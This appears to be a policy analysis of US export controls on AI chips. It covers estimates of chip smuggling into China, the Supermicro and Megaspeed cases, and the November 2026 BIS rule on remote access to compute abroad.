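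These orders support Huang's claim that customers are attached to Nvidia's software, but they weaken his warning that controls will quickly break that attachment. Four years after the first controls, Chinese companies would still rather wait for a workstation card than rely on domestic chips alone. Shortage explains some of this demand, since a company that can't get enough compute will order any chip it might be able to get.

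Faster growth in Chinese production would be good evidence against this view of Huawei, for example if Chinese factories made high-bandwidth memory in large quantities or Huawei's output rose as a share of Nvidia's. Reports of large models trained on Chinese chips are weaker evidence. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is true, Chinese chips are good enough for serious training. But even if each chip were as fast as Huawei's 910C, the cluster would equal only about 40,000 H100s, so it wouldn't show that China can make enough chips.

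Large sales abroad would be more telling, because Huawei can't yet meet demand at home. If it began shipping tens of thousands of AI chips a year to Southeast Asia or the Gulf, either its memory shortage would have eased or Beijing would have decided that winning foreign customers was worth leaving Chinese buyers with fewer chips. Either way, refusing those countries American chips would become much riskier for the United States.

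## How much US compute reaches Chinese companies through third countries?

The roughly 90,000 H200s that Nvidia sold to China under licence in 2026 are a small part of the American compute that Chinese companies use. Smugglers had probably brought in about seven times as much by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies rent more in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia.

Sending a controlled chip to China without a licence is illegal, but renting one abroad to a Chinese company was generally legal until November 2026. A rented chip also stays where officials can find it, and the operator can end the contract, whereas nobody outside China can recall a smuggled chip.

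### Estimating smuggling from both ends

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China and about 3% of the world's.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the flow at both ends. To estimate how many chips left the supply chain, its researchers listed 12 alleged cases of diversion from indictments and press investigations, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. About 90% of that comes from two cases, one involving servers from the American company Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The researchers reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some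 chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to allow for undiscovered smuggling.

A simplified version of the calculation shows which step matters most. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of the chips that Megaspeed can't account for. With the midpoints of those ranges, the Supermicro case, the Megaspeed case and the ten smaller ones come to:

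106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000 ≈ 190,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch's central guess is that the allegations are 80% accurate, which leaves about 152,000. The total then depends on the share of smuggling that comes to light:

| Share detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% (Epoch's median) | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch's full simulation, which varies all the inputs at once, gives a median of 530,000 for this side and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone therefore produces nearly the whole range. (A note to the report gives 60% instead of 80% as the upper end, which would raise the last figure in the table to about 250,000.)

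The 25% detection rate is based partly on the rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). Epoch expects investigators to detect more of the illicit chip trade than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

At the other end, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. It assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers, because some companies arrange their own supply. For example, if 75 sellers handled 2,000 chips each, they would handle 150,000 a year, and the total smuggled would be about 183,000. This method gives an estimate of 700,000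 H100-equivalents over the two years, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Reporters can find these sellers because reselling the chips isn't illegal inside China. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. A seller can advertise chips it doesn't have, or the same chips as another seller.

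Epoch combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The two medians are close, which is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that they would overlap even if one estimate were badly wrong.

### How independent are the estimates?

CNAS had earlier made an estimate for 2024, and ChinaTalk made one for 2025. Epoch's comparison gives these medians:

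| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents in both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

All three estimates have large error ranges. CNAS's 90% interval for 2024 runs from about 20,000 to 800,000 chips, and ChinaTalk's interval for both years runs from 194,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

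The agreement between the three estimates is limited evidence because two of them rely partly on the third. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch used CNAS's ranges for sellers and volumes. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

Epoch's chip counts are about 25% higher than the other estimates, but its compute figures are about 50% higher because it assumes that smugglers moved newer chips. The evidence for 2025 supports this assumption. The Financial Times found that Nvidia's B200, which is more than twice as fast as an H100, was the most widely available smuggled chip in mid-2025, and the Supermicro indictment also involves B200s.

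IFP found that each doubling of compute is worth about three and a quarter months, which allows a rough estimate of what smuggling is worth to China. Without smuggled chips, China would have had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 multiplies that by about 1.5, which is worth about two months. Epoch's lower bound for smuggling would be worth about one month and its upper bound almost four. These estimates assume that the leading Chinese labs get the same share of smuggled chips as of all others, but nobody knows whether they do.

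### What trade records show

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a check that doesn't depend on sellers or detection rates. It compared Chinese and Malaysian customs data for 2024 and 2025 and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well. China doesn't ban the trade, so importers have little reason to hide the chips from Chinese customs, but exporters have good reason to hide where the chips are going.

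The Supermicro servers cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch's median for all countries.

The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, goods may pass through a third port that the exporter records as the destination. Some of the servers may also have contained no controlled chips. Epoch says only that the data are consistent with smuggling. But if most of the gap does reflect smuggled chips, Malaysia alone would account for well over half of Epoch's lower bound, which would make the lowest estimates hard to believe.

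Public documents show far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That is less than half a per cent of the Malaysian trade gap. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

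Seizures are small too. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 servers worth about $12.2 million on 15 October 2026. The officers linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five attempts, including one in June with 72 servers. If each of those was worth the same, the two seizures total about $41 million, roughly 1% of the previous two years' trade gap. The officers declined to name the servers' final destination.

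### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers to China. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and that many of them went on to China. Prosecutors specify how much reached China for only one period, from late April to mid-May 2025, when the servers sent there were allegedly worth at least $510 million.

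The difference between those two sums matters for Epoch's estimate. At the average price in the case, $510 million buys about 29,000 H100-equivalents and the full $2.5 billion buys 141,000. If only the smaller amount had reached China, the central figure in the simplified calculation would drop from 610,000 to about 365,000. But the indictment also alleges that the company had no capacity to store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China, so Epoch's assumption that at least half did seems fair.

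One of the three defendants, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another defendant, Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges. The third was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro isn't a defendant and has cut ties with all three. Sun's plea leaves little doubt that there was a smuggling scheme, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China.

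Prosecutors also allege that the defendants misled Supermicro's compliance staff and a Commerce Department inspector. If so, a site visit that finds nothing wrong is weaker evidence than it seems, and the detection rate may be towards the lower end of Epoch's range.

Other cases are smaller. In October 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade, a computer supplier, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Those charges are also unproven.

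### Megaspeed

No court has considered the case against Megaspeed. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 are the "missing" chips in Epoch's list. They amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents because most are Blackwells.

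Chips can be missing from such a count because they are in storage or in transit, so Epoch allows that none may have gone to China. A later NDTV report, *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, suggests that some did. It says Indonesian police raided a local Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 and found rows of server racks without their AI chips. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of the chips Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported had gone to China.

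The Information, a technology news site, made a much larger allegation in 2026. It reported that a network including Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters couldn't verify this. The $7.5 billion exceeds the value of the imports that Bloomberg found for Megaspeed, so other companies would have had to supply a large share of the chips. Even if the allegation is true, it shouldn't add 240,000 chips to Epoch's total, because that estimate already allows for a large amount of undiscovered smuggling.

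Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Nvidia has dismissed claims of smuggling as "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, though it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

The US government moved more slowly. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a November 2026 joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials a month later. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments announced no charges against Megaspeed but reported 17 defendants in six other chip smuggling investigations.

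On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything that US export rules cover, and the department will refuse applications by default. One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

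News reports about Jensen Huang's ties to Megaspeed's former head had also led to his brief resignation from Nvidia that month.

Analysts disagree about how much the blacklisting achieves. McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, points out that the Commerce Department left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. But the foreign direct product rule for AI chips already applies worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. That point is convincing for AI chips, so the omission mainly matters for weaker ones. Nvidia also says it stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the blacklisting, which therefore probably had little effect on the company's supply.

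### Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

The best documents on renting also come from Megaspeed. Reuters reviewed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totalling $13.3 billion. The records do not show who finally used the compute or any hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The total is also a poor guide to the number of chips. It mixes contracts with deposits and loans, and includes about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

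One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion that Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, paid for 615 computing systems. Another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, roughly the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If each system is one of these racks, the smaller entry covers about 32,000 chips and the two together cover about 76,000. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is between 80,000 and 190,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether the entries overlap. The records don't show how many of the systems arrived.

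Apex also lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Loans like this make it harder to distinguish renting chips abroad, which was generally legal, from owning them there, which needed a licence. An operator financed by its customer is less independent than one that only rents chips to that customer, even if the deal was legal.

Evidence on other companies is thinner. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly arranged to use 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia, or about 90,000 H100-equivalents if they are as fast as the Blackwells above. In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips overseas. Fortune (June 2025) covered a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had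 flown to Malaysia to build models in data centres there and planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report.

The White House's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand is harder to assess. China's embassy rejected it, but it fits with anonymous reports that Moonshot would release models much less often without its overseas compute. Those reports don't identify a site or a number of chips. Even if the claim is true, the training may have been legal at the time, provided Moonshot rented the chips from a non-Chinese company.

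The only notable estimate of the total is in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts from the roughly 16 million that US cloud companies own and subtracts what American labs use. The upper end of the range is very unlikely, since it is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for all the compute that Chinese companies can use, at home and abroad.

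ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million allows another rough check. Epoch's figures imply that about 2 million of that was inside China at the end of 2025, so Chinese companies would be renting the other 800,000 abroad, slightly more than the median estimate for smuggling. But either total could easily be wrong by more than 800,000, so this shows only that renting is probably on a similar scale to smuggling. If all the chips were delivered, the Alibaba and ByteDance deals would account for between a fifth and a third of the 800,000.

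The same chip can't count towards both the smuggling and rental estimates, since it is either in China or abroad. But Megaspeed's missing chips could belong in either estimate. If they are found in a Malaysian data centre that serves Alibaba, the smuggling estimate should fall and the rental estimate should rise.

Renting may also have been set to grow. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, the New York Times reported that a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027, with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best servers, was expected to supply a large Chinese technology company. Cloud operators don't publish how much they rent to Chinese companies, but the reporting requirements in the November 2026 rule could give the US government its first systematic figures.

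## What does the November 2026 remote access rule do?

The remote access rule makes two main changes. A data centre outside the United States now needs a licence to rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and other restricted countries. Most shipments of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, whoever will use the chips.

BIS published the rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS takes comments until January 2027. The rule is 132 pages long, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

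### The threshold for renting

Anyone who ships AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. A company counts as being from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

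The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s. According to National Law Review, five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 or four of its GB300 are enough to exceed it. An Alibaba subsidiary paid Megaspeed a deposit for 615 systems. If each was a full GB200 rack, the deal covered more than 130 times the threshold.

A data centre can still rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies without this licence. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, these chips could repeat GPT-3's training in about 12 days. They would take over ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, where the AI Diffusion Rule's special limits on training began. They could also hold 18 copies of Kimi K3. The threshold therefore restricts training models much more than running them, especially because a Chinese company could run its models on a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected operators.

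An operator can't get under the threshold by splitting the chips between linked data centres, because BIS counts them together. Data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources and workloads as one system, even if the connection is only digital. Most large clouds probably fit that description, so they may have to add up their Chinese customers across several countries.

It is less clear whether BIS adds different customers together. WilmerHale says the threshold counts the access that companies from restricted countries receive at linked sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track each customer group against the threshold. An operator with ten unrelated Chinese tenants using 500 H100s each would be far over the threshold if BIS counts them together, but under it if BIS counts them separately.

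The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, a data centre must include a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or provides models to one. Taken literally, this means a French developer that rents 1,000 H100s in France and supplies its model to a Chinese firm could bring the data centre under the rule, even if nobody in China uses the chips. BIS may not intend the rule to apply this broadly.

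BIS will review applications case by case, but it hasn't explained what would make it approve or refuse one. It can also tell a company directly that a particular shipment needs a licence.

### Knowing who owns the tenants

The rule makes it much harder for a supplier to excuse itself by saying it didn't know of a prohibited use. Before shipping, the supplier has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt first.

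These checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control, which BIS says will stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Most of the law firms describe the licence requirement itself as covering companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies owned or controlled by individuals there. A Singaporean start-up whose majority owner lives in Shanghai would have no Chinese parent company, but a cautious supplier would probably treat it as Chinese.

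Katten recommends that operators write contracts that forbid resale to restricted users and give the operator rights to audit, suspend and terminate. It also advises lenders to check for export control problems before financing a data centre. The rule may therefore affect projects that never apply for a licence.

### When the tenants change

A data centre might open with only Malaysian customers and later rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies to whoever has the chips at the time, including a company that had no part in importing them. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement.

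Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that needs new chips every year. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't make clear what happens to an operator that applies but doesn't receive a licence in time.

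### The exemption for recommendation systems

Compute doesn't count if the data centre provides it only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that chooses which videos to show or products to suggest. The rule still requires the arrangement to be reported to BIS, including the customer and the amount of compute. The exemption could help a company like ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations.

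BIS has defined it narrowly. A system that generates any new text, images, video or software doesn't qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. An operator would have to make sure a tenant never used the same chips to run a chatbot overnight, when fewer people are watching videos.

Katten also found an apparent contradiction between the regulation, which exempts these systems, and its preamble, which allows existing services for them to continue for only 90 days before they need a licence. BIS has published instructions for claiming the exemption, which suggests that it intends the exemption to last.

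### Licences for five more countries

BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Sending AI chips to these countries, or transferring them within one, now requires a licence. In reviewing each application, BIS will consider how good the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement.

The exporter does not need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but must send BIS a monthly report instead. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report must include the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Together with the licence applications from everyone else, these reports should give the US government a fairly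 complete record of new legal shipments to the five countries.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse export control status for the whole country.

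The rule keeps the licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates and the list of exempt buyers, both of which BIS introduced in July 2026. Legal 500 and Greenberg Traurig describe it this way, but Holland & Knight lists the requirement as new. Buyers that aren't on the list get a presumption of approval when they apply for a licence. Even G42, which is on the list, would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company.

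The rule also restricts companies that get compute by designing their own AI chips and having foreign factories make them. Chip factories and packaging companies now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips for a designer, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who can't qualify as authorised and so need individual approval.

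### Two neighbours in Malaysia

Suppose that a Malaysian company runs a data centre with 5,000 H100s and has rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company since before November 2026. An American company owns an identical site next door, with an identical tenant. Each tenant has access to:

1,000 × 15,832 = 15.8 million TPP

That is over the 12 million threshold. It is also 20% of each site's compute, which matters for an older rule on chips that an exporter supplies "for" a Chinese company.

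| Requirement | Malaysian owner | American owner |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for new chips because the site is in Malaysia | Yes | No, but the exporter reports monthly |
| Licence for new chips because of the Chinese tenant | Yes | Yes |
| Licence to keep serving the tenant after 17 February 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Licence under the older rule | No, unless the tenant bought the chips | No, unless the tenant bought the chips |
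| Checks on who owns the customers | Yes | Yes |

The owners' positions differ more if they rent fewer chips to their Chinese tenants. If each limits its Chinese tenant to 750 H100s, or 11.9 million TPP, the American company no longer needs a licence for anything in the table. The Malaysian company still needs one for new chips, even if it drops its Chinese tenant.

The delay could be expensive. In the financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre described earlier, a year's wait for power cost a US site about $550 million. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 5.5 megawatts, so at the same rate, an operator that doubled the site would lose about $2.5 million for each month the new capacity stood empty. The loss would be smaller if the operator could delay paying for the chips. BIS hasn't yet shown how quickly it will decide.

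### Was some of this already illegal?

Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. In the new rule's preamble, BIS asserts that this requirement has always applied not only when chips are sent to such a company, but also when the company buys them, directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's compute. BIS wants companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

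Many companies had understood the law differently because BIS's earlier guidance placed renting out compute outside the export regulations. National Law Review treats the new reading as retroactive and notes that data centres were built in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers, apparently in compliance with the law.

BIS's reading is reasonable for a data centre that a Chinese company paid for and has to itself, since one could fairly say the exporter is supplying those chips for that company. The words "for an entity" less clearly support a 50% limit. A court might accept the reading for future shipments but refuse to let BIS punish companies for past ones, because the companies had no fair warning.

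Self-reporting doesn't guarantee a light penalty. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Bosch disclosed its own shipments to Huawei and cooperated, but still had to pay half the shipments' value. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, had to pay $252 million for $126 million worth of illegal exports to China, the legal maximum of twice their value. The law firm Katten advises companies to talk to a lawyer before they disclose anything.

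The 50% test still matters under the new rule because it is stricter than the 12 million TPP threshold in data centres with fewer than about 1,500 H100s. In November, Nvidia instructed that data centres should get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. A data centre that did so would pass the 50% test but could still exceed the TPP threshold. If Chinese companies used the other 49%, any site with more than about 1,550 H100s would be over the threshold.

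### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but doesn't explicitly mention renting. BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of chips through cloud services. Congress hasn't passed it. The law firm WilmerHale doubts whether existing law covers every part of the rule.

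BIS's support for the bill is only weak evidence that it lacked the power, because an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has. Whether BIS had the power also depends on which part of the rule is at issue. BIS has long required licences for chips that will go into Chinese supercomputers, so refusing a shipment because of how a data centre will use the chips is an ordinary export control. Requiring a licence when the tenants change is more open to legal challenge. The regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, but an operator could argue that the use hasn't changed because the chips are still being rented out.

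The 90-day requirement seems to have the weakest legal basis. When a Chinese company keeps renting chips that arrived two years ago, nobody exports anything and the use doesn't change. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition a licence would lift in these cases. Operators may comply anyway for fear of losing future chips.

That threat also makes a court challenge less likely. A Malaysian operator that sued BIS would be suing the agency that decides its licence applications. The 2018 act also exempts BIS's work from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a company would have to make the harder argument that BIS had exceeded its powers.

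### Why Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting

In its press release, BIS describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Agencies rarely say so openly that others wrote their rules. WilmerHale sees the wording as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

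The government hasn't explained the wording. Commerce officials may have doubted the legal basis, disagreed with the policy or wanted others to take responsibility for its effects on trade. The scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed may have affected the timing, since Jensen Huang resigned four days before the rule appeared. But the scandal can hardly explain the whole rule, because 132 pages of export regulations take longer than four days to write, and lawyers had long expected a rule like it.

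The split could matter more once applications arrive. BIS will run the licensing, and "case by case" gives its officials wide discretion over how strictly to apply a rule that others wrote.

### The advantage to American cloud companies

The exemption for American recipients lets a company like Microsoft expand in Malaysia while its local competitors wait for licences. As in the Gulf, security is a reason to trust American operators more. But the exemption favours a large American cloud even over a careful local operator with no Chinese tenants. BIS could narrow the difference by quickly approving local companies with good records, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done for its approved operators.

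American companies have another advantage at home. National Law Review notes that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them haven't been exported. Under this rule, a Chinese company that has to give up 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could rent the same number in Virginia without a licence.

This gap is hard to reconcile with the rule's stated purpose. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS wants to prevent companies from restricted countries from using American compute to develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or shift the military balance. A model that a Chinese company trains in Virginia could help with these as much as one it trains in Malaysia. The US government can investigate a domestic site more easily, and the compute shortage may leave few large clusters for Chinese companies to rent, but neither replaces a rule. The Remote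 Access Security Act could probably close the gap, since it would give BIS power over remote use as well as exports.

### Chips that report their location

A supplier can follow every step of the new customer checks and still sell to a data centre that ships the chips on to China. Location verification, which limits how far away a chip can be by timing its replies to a server, is meant to catch this. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

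greatest possible distance in kilometres = 150 × reply time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia or parts of Indonesia, but not in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, which would cause false alarms, but nothing can make it look closer. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy, because otherwise a smuggler could leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

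The method needs no satellite receiver and reveals only a rough position. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that can estimate where its chips are. A smuggler would not install it, so the Chip Security Act would make checks compulsory. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days and required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted.

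Location checks and the remote access rule cover each other's weaknesses. The checks would have exposed the dummy servers that prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants used to mislead inspectors, if the real chips had stopped responding from their expected location. The checks can't identify tenants, but the rule requires suppliers and operators to do so. Neither would help much with chips that smugglers have already taken to China, unless those chips could be made to accept new software.

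### What the new Congress may do

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but chip controls have divided the parties less than most subjects. A Republican-led House committee unanimously supported the Chip Security Act, and WilmerHale describes some bipartisan support for the Remote Access Security Act. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass.

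Passing the Remote Access Security Act would settle most of the argument about BIS's authority. President Trump could sign it without reversing his policy, since his administration has already issued a rule that depends on BIS having that authority. A bill that also covered data centres in the United States would be harder to pass, because American cloud companies would lose customers.

Congress could also influence how the rule works without passing a law on remote access, by giving BIS more staff to read the monthly reports and decide applications, or by holding hearings on why Treasury directed the drafting. Holland & Knight already advises companies to prepare for enforcement inquiries. For many data centres, the most immediate question is whether BIS can process their applications by 17 February, six weeks after the new Congress meets.

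## How do countries that want US chips respond to the limits?

Most governments that want American chips have cooperated with the limits. Singapore and Malaysia help to monitor chips on their territory, and about two dozen countries have signed an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. Several governments are also trying to get more compute at home, and Brazil is testing Chinese chips while it tries to buy American ones. Few countries can offer Washington as much money and electricity as the Gulf states did.

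### Singapore offers inspections

The day after BIS announced the remote access rule, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies there use advanced chips. Wong said the government tracks these chips and knows "exactly how they are deployed" in the country's data centres, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

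Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls. Singapore Customs' *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025) explains that Singapore's controls follow international agreements and UN sanctions, whereas several countries have imposed chip controls unilaterally. The police can still pursue a company for fraud or false declarations under Singapore's own laws. Chen's *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* counts five people charged over alleged frauds involving Nvidia chips between February 2025 and November 2026.

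The tracking covers chips inside Singapore, where diversion is least likely. These make up about 1% of Nvidia's sales, but another 21% are only billed there. Nvidia billed $10.2 billion to Singapore in the quarter to July 2025, so about $9.7 billion worth of products probably went straight to other countries. Wong has acknowledged that his government lacks full information on where such chips end up.

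The United States has some of that information but hasn't always shared it. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and realised only around June that BIS was interested in the company too, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. BIS had opened its own investigation in 2024. Singapore later asked American law enforcement and the server maker Supermicro for help but received little from either. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information.

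Singapore's cooperation hasn't yet won it an exemption from the new licence requirement. The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports that the two governments are discussing how American officials could do their own enforcement in Singapore. Jacob Helberg of the US State Department has said he wants Singapore to help set the standard for trusted AI data centres. That role could be valuable if BIS approves licences faster for sites that meet the standard.

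### Malaysia has more to lose

Malaysia approved RM350.4 billion of investment in the first nine months of 2026, of which RM123.5 billion (35%) was for data centres and cloud computing. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators in November that they should comply with US rules or not operate in Malaysia.

Malaysia had begun to tighten its controls well before then. It already had export controls under a 2010 law, and in July 2025 it added requirements for anyone exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). On 12 November 2026, four days before BIS announced its rule, Johari said a new law would make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. The government expects to put the bill to Parliament in 2027.

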